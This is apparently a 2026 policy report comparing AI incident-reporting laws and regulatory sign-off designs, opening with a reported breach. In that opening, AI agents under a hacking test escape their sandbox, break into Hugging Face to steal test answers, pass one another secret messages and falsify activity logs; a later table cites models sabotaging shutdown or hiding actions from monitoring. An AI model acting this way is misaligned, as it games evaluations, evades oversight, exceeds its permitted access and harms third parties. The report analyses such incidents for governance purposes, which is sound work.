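*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

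California's law, SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
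3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But they doubted the breach met the last condition, because the damage was far from a catastrophe.

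At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This is good evidence of deception, but the state had already given its view. Arnold and Llerena object to the law mainly because a developer has to know how dangerous an incident was before the duty to report applies, although reports are supposed to help governments find that out.

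SB 53 has a similar gap for stolen models. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft.

### Four reporting duties

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds of incident, as does an Illinois law, SB 315. The European Union's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, which companies use for sensitive purposes such as hiring or medical care. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's equivalent of frontier models.

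| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Trigger | The four kinds of incident above | The same four kinds | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | The same harms |
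| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A national regulator | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| What the public sees | An anonymous yearly summary from January 2027 | An anonymous yearly summary from January 2028 | No required list of incidents | No required list of incidents |
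| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each country within EU limits | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Originally due in August 2026, with a delay proposed | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

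The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The rules would instead start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Every member state and the European Parliament had approved or accepted the original dates, so this delay, like those in Oakland, came after the law had passed.

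The American fines are small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3 percent fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's largest fine for a single violation. Both states also limit the fines to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report but face no fine under these laws if they don't.

It is too early to say how many reports these duties produce. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its first summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A published count of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the trigger was too narrow or that companies were ignoring the law. ARI's *Why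 SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The price of a governor's signature

Both states passed their laws only after a governor had rejected or rewritten a stronger version. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it. The bill's author, state Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it less than nine months later.

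An earlier version of SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). At one stage the bill still required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing almost all of it with California's text, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. But the largest fines, which were $10 million and $30 million in the original bill according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, fell to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the act in December. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes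 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026.

The triggers also became narrower. Both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have required reports of some incidents that only raised the risk of serious harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request. The final laws require actual harm in three of their four categories. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI breach. He has an interest in defending his bill, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the breach did not raise the risk enough, but the earlier wording would have given the state a better case.

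Narrow triggers therefore seem to have been one of the concessions needed for adoption, but the same negotiations also covered audits, fines and liability, so it is hard to say how much the narrow triggers alone helped. Adoption was also slower than it looks, since California took almost two years from Wiener's first bill in February 2024 to get a reporting duty into force.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's narrow scope, arguing that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies free to experiment and let the state later write rules for demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. A narrow trigger also keeps trivial reports from overwhelming a small office. But a near-miss also demonstrates a risk, and under SB 53 the state may never hear of it. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised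 access by agents at Anthropic and Meta.

The range of incidents that must be reported under California's SB 53 will be hard to widen. Newsom's spokesperson said that the law was designed for updates as threats evolve, and it requires the state's technology department to recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what must be reported. The Office of Emergency Services cannot change that definition itself, so widening it would again need the approval of both houses of the legislature and the governor. New York's office, by contrast, can write regulations and may require more information after an incident.

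OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the breach, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A new bill would need the same sign-offs as SB 53 did, but they should now be easier to get.

President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. Congress could still remove the state duties. A House draft of June 2026 would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models. For now, the veto points in Congress that have held up the Chip Security Act are also protecting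 California's SB 53 from being overridden.

### A law that passed before anyone settled its scope

Congress took a different approach to cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022 as part of a large spending bill, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyberattack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces support for the law to fear of Russian attacks and to earlier attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial fuel pipeline.

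Congress set the deadlines but left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to decide by rule which organisations and attacks the law would cover. The reporting duty could not start until CISA finished that rule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule that would cover more than 300,000 organisations |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule |
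| July 2026 | CISA expects to finish by September |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA sends the final rule to the White House for review |
| 10 November 2026 | The rule is still under review |

Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) gives the date of the October step, and Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) is the source for the last entry. Reporting to CISA under the law was still voluntary more than four and a half years after Congress passed it.

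The rule needed few formal sign-offs in that time, mainly from CISA, its parent department and the White House. A shutdown of the parent department disrupted the schedule, and CISA was short of staff. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, found the agency still preparing to hire in September, while it was finalising the rule.

The rule's breadth also slowed it, because hundreds of thousands of organisations had a reason to comment. The White House review opened another round of meetings with them, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Many already report attacks to other agencies and wanted the new rule to match those agencies' requirements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White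 House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

California avoided this delay by defining in SB 53 itself what triggers a report, so the reporting duty took effect three months after the governor signed the bill. But California reached agreement quickly by limiting the law to a handful of companies. CIRCIA is broader, and Congress agreed on it quickly by postponing the argument over scope. The bill might never have passed if every definition had to be settled in advance.

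### Sign-offs inside the company

Several people inside a company may have to approve an incident report even when no outside body does. An engineer has to notice something odd, security staff have to confirm it, a lawyer has to decide whether it meets the legal definition, and an executive may want to approve the wording. If each of the four forwards a genuine incident 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 66 of every 100 incidents reach the government.

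OpenAI's breach shows that the first steps can fail. According to the company's technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were escaping their test environments. A shorter legal deadline would not have helped at that stage, because California's 15-day limit starts only when the developer discovers a critical safety incident.

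New York closes part of this gap. Its 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. A lawyer who spends a month on the formal determination therefore risks missing the deadline.

The lawyer has reason to be cautious. Both states require the report to explain why the incident qualifies, so a company reporting deception by a model must state that the model showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report is exempt from public records requests, but California's office can share it with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Neither law protects the company from a lawsuit or a fine over what it discloses. If the company doesn't report the incident and the attorney general finds out, it could be fined at most $1 million.

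Employees can sometimes report a danger without the company's approval. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal channel. But this protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed it. An engineer on another team who noticed the problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and so may not cover an incident that falls below the threshold.

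Each additional recipient can add to the internal work. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how one attack on an electricity or water company can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. An AI developer could owe reports to California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. If three people had to approve each form, one incident would need 12 internal sign-offs when the security staff were busiest.

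So far the American states have limited this problem. Their definitions of an incident match, and one document could serve both California and New York because they ask for the same four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Both states can also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, although New York asks for a copy.

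### Reports from pilots

Aviation has a scheme that avoids most of these internal sign-offs. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and crashed into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

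The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that licensed them and could suspend them. So in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots, and it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member can report a safety problem to NASA without asking an employer. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and warn the FAA or others of urgent hazards. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. Aviation workers therefore gain something by reporting, whereas an AI developer that reports an incident mostly takes on risk.

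The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976. This shows that a voluntary scheme with very broad reporting criteria can attract many reports, though the counts don't measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report.

A neutral recipient and protection from punishment could also make AI engineers more willing to report near-misses. Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation, because only a few companies train frontier models, while thousands of flights depart every hour. Anyone in the industry could identify the source of an anonymous report about hundreds of agents escaping a hacking test. The same problem will affect California's yearly summary, since a description detailed enough to be useful may also identify the company.

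### The case for powers to investigate

After the breach, Arnold and Llerena argued for wider reporting duties backed by powers to investigate. They would require a report when an incident is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety measures, even if nobody was harmed. The duty would cover unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

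They think it is reasonable to require reports on a wide range of events as long as each report takes little work. A developer could send a brief notice at once and the details after the emergency, and could cover less urgent events in periodic reports. They also warn that if companies had to report only the risks found in their own assessments, they would have a reason to assess less, so the law would need to set a minimum standard for assessments.

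The case for investigations is that officials often don't know which details they need until after an incident. The reports SB 53 requires would not reveal how well OpenAI had built its sandbox, what instructions it had given the agents or how long it took to notice the escape. At an event on 24 August, Arnold said, "Voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient", according to LawAI, where he works on US policy.

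The independent inquiry into the breach supports him. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could investigate only because OpenAI let them in. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. OpenAI therefore had an informal veto over parts of the inquiry. A legal power to investigate would remove that veto. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation, but only after OpenAI made the breach public.

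Staff could be more guarded about reporting incidents if their reports went to investigators with legal powers. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. A similar division for AI would let engineers report near-misses in confidence while a separate body demanded records after serious incidents.

Either body would need people who understand the reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. New York charges large developers the cost of running its office, which should protect the office's budget when reports increase, but SB 53 contains no such charge.

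## Designs that change what silence means

Governments and agencies often fail to give a sign-off without deciding to refuse it. If a procedure treats silence as refusal, a request that nobody has read can block a measure just as a veto would. Several existing arrangements let parties object but do not count silence as an objection. Mutual recognition reduces the number of sign-offs needed by letting one country's test results count in others.

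| Arrangement | Sign-offs that disappear | Who can still object | What keeps it accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance of ship safety rules | Separate acceptance by two-thirds of governments | A large enough group can stop a rule, and any one government can opt out | A two-thirds vote beforehand, and written objections that every government sees |
| Adjustments to ozone limits | Ratification by each government | Any government can argue and vote against a change at the meeting | Scientific assessments and six months' notice |
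| Aviation standards | Each government's approval | A majority of states can reject a standard, and any state can depart from it | A duty to declare departures |
| US base-closure lists | A vote in Congress on each closure | The president or Congress, but only to the whole list | Published criteria and public hearings |
| Mutual recognition of chemical tests | A repeat of the same test in each country | Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical | Inspections of laboratories |

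### Tacit acceptance at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping. Under its 1960 safety convention, governments first had to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority. Two-thirds of the member governments then had to accept it individually, and it took effect a year later, according to the treaty text in *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, on the legal database i-law. IMO's *Conventions* reports that governments adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances to take effect.

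Opposition was probably not the reason, because a two-thirds majority had already voted for each amendment. In 1974 governments also put all of them into a new convention, which needed its own ratifications and took effect only in May 1980, more than 13 years after the first of the amendments.

The 1974 convention made silence count as acceptance for amendments to most of its technical rules. Once a two-thirds majority has adopted an amendment, governments normally have two years to object, though they can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later. By 2016 the convention had 162 parties, so an amendment would have needed acceptances from 108 governments under the old two-thirds rule, whereas blocking one by number alone takes 55 objections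 under tacit acceptance.

A government that objects is not bound, and any government can take up to an extra year. But under the text that i-law reproduces, other countries need not accept an objecting government's ship safety certificates on the disputed matter.

IMO still uses explicit acceptance for changes to its founding convention, so explicit and tacit acceptance can be compared within one organisation. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also requires ratification for changes to its founding treaty.

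| Change | What it needed | Adopted | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to the 1960 ship safety convention | Acceptance by two-thirds | 1966 to 1973 | Never |
| Technical amendments to the 1974 convention | Too few objections to stop them | May 2018 | January 2020 |
| A new status for an IMO committee | Acceptance by two-thirds | November 1991 | December 2008 |
| Changes to three articles of IMO's founding convention | Acceptance by two-thirds | November 1993 | November 2002 |
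| A larger ICAO Council | 128 ratifications | October 2016 | June 2026 |

IMO says amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to take effect under tacit acceptance, but it chooses the date, so the wait can be longer. Amendments from May 2016 took effect about 43 months later, on the same day in January 2020 as three later batches, according to dates listed by i-law. The comparison with the founding conventions is imperfect, since governments may feel less urgency about committee seats than about fire safety, but 17 years is still a long wait for a change that two-thirds of the members had voted for.

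Changing the default did much less for a measure with determined opponents. In 2025 the IMO's members agreed on a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions, but still had to adopt it formally. At the adoption meeting that October, the United States proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the plan (Wittels, 2025, *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*). The committee then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year (The Waterways Journal, 2025, *IMO Delays Net-Zero Framework Vote*).

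The United States later argued that tacit acceptance was not appropriate "given the magnitude of the issue", as quoted in *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* in Shipping Telegraph. Supporters of the plan replied that IMO had used the procedure for more than 50 years, according to *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* in Lloyd's List. The American objection has some force, because a government that accidentally accepts a rule by not responding has more to lose if the rule is a worldwide charge on shipping than if it concerns lifeboats.

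In December 2026 members put off adoption again. They approved a weaker text as the basis for more talks, and ships would not have to comply before 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Tacit acceptance could not prevent the delay, because it starts only after adoption. Opponents of an AI treaty with the same clause could also stall it by postponing adoption.

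### Ozone limits that bind the outvoted

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets its parties tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without each country ratifying the change. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision then binds every party, normally six months after formal notice. A government that loses the vote can escape the new limit only by leaving the treaty.

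The parties have used this power at seven meetings. The original text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 2*, required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, from mid-1998. The current text requires developed countries to end all but essential uses from January 1996. Adjustments can also take effect quickly. The parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and it came into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*.

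Adding a new family of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol is harder. In 2016 the parties agreed to cover HFCs, which had replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. That amendment needed at least 20 ratifications and could not take effect before 2019.

A clause like the one in the ozone treaty would help with the problem that Scharpf's work suggests, in which one government can stop the others from lowering an outdated computation threshold. But the ozone clause works because governments ratified a treaty that contained it, and no comparable treaty limits AI development. Those governments could also measure the chemicals they were cutting in tonnes. Regulators can count the operations used to train a model, but that count is a rougher measure of danger because developers keep learning to do more with less computation.

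Countries would also argue over an AI treaty's voting rule. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote also had to represent at least half of all consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way, the United States could probably block any change alone.

### Aviation standards and unanswered letters

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and typically takes about two years to get a new one from proposal to adoption. After its Council adopts a standard, member states have a few months to disapprove, and the standard fails only if more than half of them do. That had not happened when IMIBO's *ICAO Amendment Process* described the procedure. A state that cannot or will not comply must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

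States often stay silent when asked to comment on proposed changes. ICAO (2016) examined 61 letters that requested such comments between 2011 and 2015. On average, states answered 28 percent of them. China and Greece answered 59 each, and thirty states answered none.

At that rate, about 53 of the 191 states would reply to a given letter. Even if all 53 agreed, they would be too few to pass a change that needs acceptance by two-thirds, or to stop one that takes effect unless a majority objects. These figures are only a guide to a formal vote, because the letters were consultations before the Council's vote and strong opposition would presumably bring in more replies.

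Whether silence indicates consent depends on why a state did not answer. ICAO suggests that some states did not realise they should reply when they had no objection, in which case counting their silence as consent is accurate. It also mentions wrong contact details, too few staff and proposals too technical for some states to handle, and silence for those reasons is not evidence that a state agrees.

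The duty to declare differences has worked badly. In 2013 ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* called the situation "far from satisfactory". Some declarations took an average of 22 months to appear in print after the change took effect, and many states could not keep up with the number of amendments. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a state with no declared difference was following the standard or had not done the paperwork.

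AI testing standards would probably need updating more often than aviation standards, and many of the institutes involved are small. Countries also have a stronger reason to follow aviation rules, because their airlines want to land abroad. An AI developer can serve foreign users over the internet without physically entering their countries.

### A list that Congress could only reject whole

The US Congress has used silence to overcome its own members' vetoes. Closing a military base eliminates jobs in some member's district, and for more than a decade before 1988 members prevented almost every major closure. A 1990 law had an independent commission choose which bases to close. The defence secretary proposed closures under published criteria, and the commission held public hearings and could change the list. The president could accept or reject the list only as a whole.

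An accepted list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days. The president could veto that resolution, so in practice Congress would have needed two-thirds of both houses to block a list. All four lists under this law, from 1991 to 2005, took effect.

The arrangement combined Bowen's packaging with a default of approval. It also let members vote publicly against a closure without being able to stop it, which may have made the losses easier to accept. The commission could overrule the Pentagon, and in 2005 it took several large bases off the Pentagon's closure list, including the submarine base at New London, Connecticut.

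A commission could draw up a list of AI testing requirements in the same way, but the politics are less favourable. Most members of Congress accepted that the country had too many bases and disagreed about which to close, whereas they don't agree that AI companies need more rules. The law creating the commission would also have to pass all the usual veto points. Congress could later decline to renew the commission, much as it rejected the Pentagon's repeated requests during the 2010s for another round of base closures.

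### Accepting another country's test results

Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed in 1981 to accept one another's safety data on chemicals. If a laboratory in one country follows the agreed test methods and quality rules, regulators in the others must accept its data. National inspectors check the laboratories. A company that wants to sell a chemical in ten countries can therefore run a toxicity test once, though each government still makes its own final decision about the chemical.

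If institutes accepted each other's test results, AI developers could avoid giving several of them separate access to the same unreleased model. But the institutes would first have to agree on how to test. In the network's first joint exercise, the teams wrote their own instructions for the reading test and got different scores for the same model. Chemists had standard methods for toxicity tests, and the substance was the same in every laboratory, but a model's results can change with its instructions, its tools and the version the developer supplies.

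Repeating a test also catches mistakes, as it did with Singapore's first score in mathematics. If institutes accept a result without checking it, they will all repeat any error in it. They could still catch some mistakes by rerunning a random sample, perhaps one test in ten, and publishing any disagreement.

### An illustration: updating an evaluation standard

Suppose the ten institutes in the international network had agreed on a standard test of hacking ability. This is an illustration and not an existing proposal. They might update the test as follows:

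1. Any two institutes can propose a change, with trial results and reasons.
2. The coordinator confirms that all ten have received it, which starts a 60-day clock.
3. The change takes effect at the end unless four institutes object in writing, and the coordinator publishes the objections.
4. An institute that objects can keep the old version but must say so whenever it reports a score.
5. Removing a test, or making one easier, needs seven institutes to vote in favour.

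The table compares this with a rule that requires seven of the ten to accept. It assumes that each institute decides independently and, if it answers, supports 90 percent of good updates and 20 percent of bad ones.

| Update | Chance that each institute answers | Passes if seven must accept | Passes unless four object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 10% | 99.9% |
| Good | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Bad | 50% | Under 0.1% | 38% |
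| Bad | 90% | Under 0.1% | 0.7% |

When half the institutes fail to answer, tacit acceptance keeps almost every good update from stalling but also lets through more than a third of the bad ones. When nine in ten answer, explicit acceptance passes nearly as many good updates and stops more bad ones. Tacit acceptance is therefore both most useful and riskiest where silence is common. Giving the institutes enough staff to read the proposals would bring much of the same benefit.

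The network has no treaty and no published voting rule, so its members would first have to agree to count silence as consent. Even then, the update would only define the standard, and no government would have to use it.

### Letting silence release a model

The same default is much more dangerous when the decision is whether to release a risky model. If an institute fails to object to a flawed hacking test in time, some testers may waste time until the institutes correct it. But if nobody examines a dangerous model before the deadline, the public gets it, and if its weights are open, nobody can recall the copies.

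Staff shortages make this worse. In the earlier example of an office that receives a requests a week and can complete c, the share still unanswered after t weeks, if the office takes them in order, is

e^(−(c − a)t)

If an office receives eight requests a week and can handle ten, about one request in 5,000 is still waiting after 30 days. If capacity falls to 8.5, the share rises to about 12 percent. A rule that allows release after 30 days of silence would then let those models out before the office had finished reviewing them. A developer could also improve its chances of early release by submitting a model when the office was busiest.

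The American testing order of June 2026 comes close to this, since a developer can apparently go ahead once the government's 30 days are over. That may be the most a voluntary scheme can do. A compulsory scheme could keep the deadline but send unanswered requests to a named senior official, much as disputed export licences move up to a higher committee. The model would stay unreleased until that official decided.

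## Designs that let one body act and check it afterwards

A law can give a decision to one official and let others review it later. This removes the wait for other approvals, but nobody else can catch a mistake before it takes effect. The full version of this design has seven parts:

1. A statute names one lead agency.
2. A legal trigger states what the agency must find before it can act.
3. The agency publishes its reasons.
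4. The decision expires on a set date unless the agency justifies it again.
5. The affected company can appeal to a court.
6. An auditor who does not answer to the agency checks how it uses the power.
7. The legislature can overrule the agency.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic came from a single decision-maker but gave no detailed reasons and left only a narrow route to court. Two weeks later, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the technology policy institute FAI, said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. A court cannot do much with an appeal if there is no written standard for the decision.

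### Inspections and complaints

Later review works only if somebody notices a bad decision. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways a legislature can find such decisions. In "police patrol" oversight, it inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or the legislature.

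McCubbins and Schwartz argued that patrols were rare because members of Congress had good reason to prefer alarms, not because they were neglecting their duty, as other scholars had thought. In a patrol, Congress spends much of its time on decisions that harm nobody, and it misses many harmful ones because it sees only a sample. With alarms, people who have a grievance do most of the searching, and the politician who helps them gets the credit.

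Complaints will correct an AI safety agency's excessive caution more reliably than its excessive leniency. If the agency wrongly withdraws a model, the developer and its customers know immediately and will complain. If it wrongly leaves a dangerous model available, the customers are content and the future victims don't know they have anything to complain about, so an agency that relies on complaints may learn that the model is dangerous only after somebody gets hurt.

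### One lead authority for data protection

The European Union has used a lead-agency design to enforce its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. This "one-stop shop", which started in May 2018, made Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, among others.

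The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. They have four weeks to object, and silence counts as agreement. If the lead rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national regulators. The Board decides by a two-thirds vote, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach two-thirds in time, so no single regulator can veto the result. But the others cannot vote until the lead writes a draft, and the GDPR requires only that it do so "without delay".

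The WhatsApp case took 33 months, and Ireland's investigation and draft decision took about 24 of them. In December 2018, Ireland began investigating what WhatsApp told its users, and it circulated the draft two years later. Eight regulators objected, the Board ruled in July 2021, and the final decision followed in September. The review raised the fine from the €30 million to €50 million Ireland had proposed to €225 million.

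A case about advertising on Facebook began with a complaint in May 2018. The draft decision took until October 2021 and the final one until the end of 2022. This time the Board rejected Ireland's reading of the law as well as the size of its proposed fine.

In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The regulator disputed the figure and pointed to complaints it had settled without a formal decision. Most cross-border cases never reach the Board, so the famous disputes are not typical, though they involve some of the companies with the most users.

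It is hard to say how much of the delay came from a lack of capacity. The cases were complicated and the companies had excellent lawyers, but critics also suspected that Ireland was reluctant to upset large employers. Whatever the cause, because Ireland was the lead regulator, its slowness delayed enforcement in all 27 countries. If each regulator had worked separately, a slow one would have delayed enforcement only in its own country.

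The GDPR lets other regulators act without the lead regulator in an emergency, on their own territory and for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used this power against Meta's behavioural advertising in July 2023. In October the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's regulator to extend the ban to all 30 countries that apply the law.

The EU has since adopted a regulation that generally gives the lead agency 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The European Commission proposed it in July 2023, and it applies only from April 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works. An AI law with one lead agency could include such a deadline from the start and let a second agency act if the first missed it.

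### Two bills for a temporary power

The Center for American Progress thinks the June controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but does not want any president to have sole power over such decisions. It proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two US House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as early attempts.

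| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
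| Published reasons | Required for final orders, with redactions | Not required |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, with renewals | None |
| Appeal to the department | A hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | A petition within 48 hours, which fails if the department does not answer in five days |
| Appeal to a court | Only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds | Within 60 days of the order |
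| Role of Congress | Receives each order within three days | Receives a report on each order |
| Largest fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Each order needs one sign-off. Both bills require the secretary to consult other officials, and the FRONTIER Act states that the secretary does not need their agreement.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before that, unless the danger is too imminent. After receiving the order, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If every step took the maximum time, the hearing process would end on day 40, and the final order would be due by day 45 and lapse on day 135. Each renewal needs a new written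 finding, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

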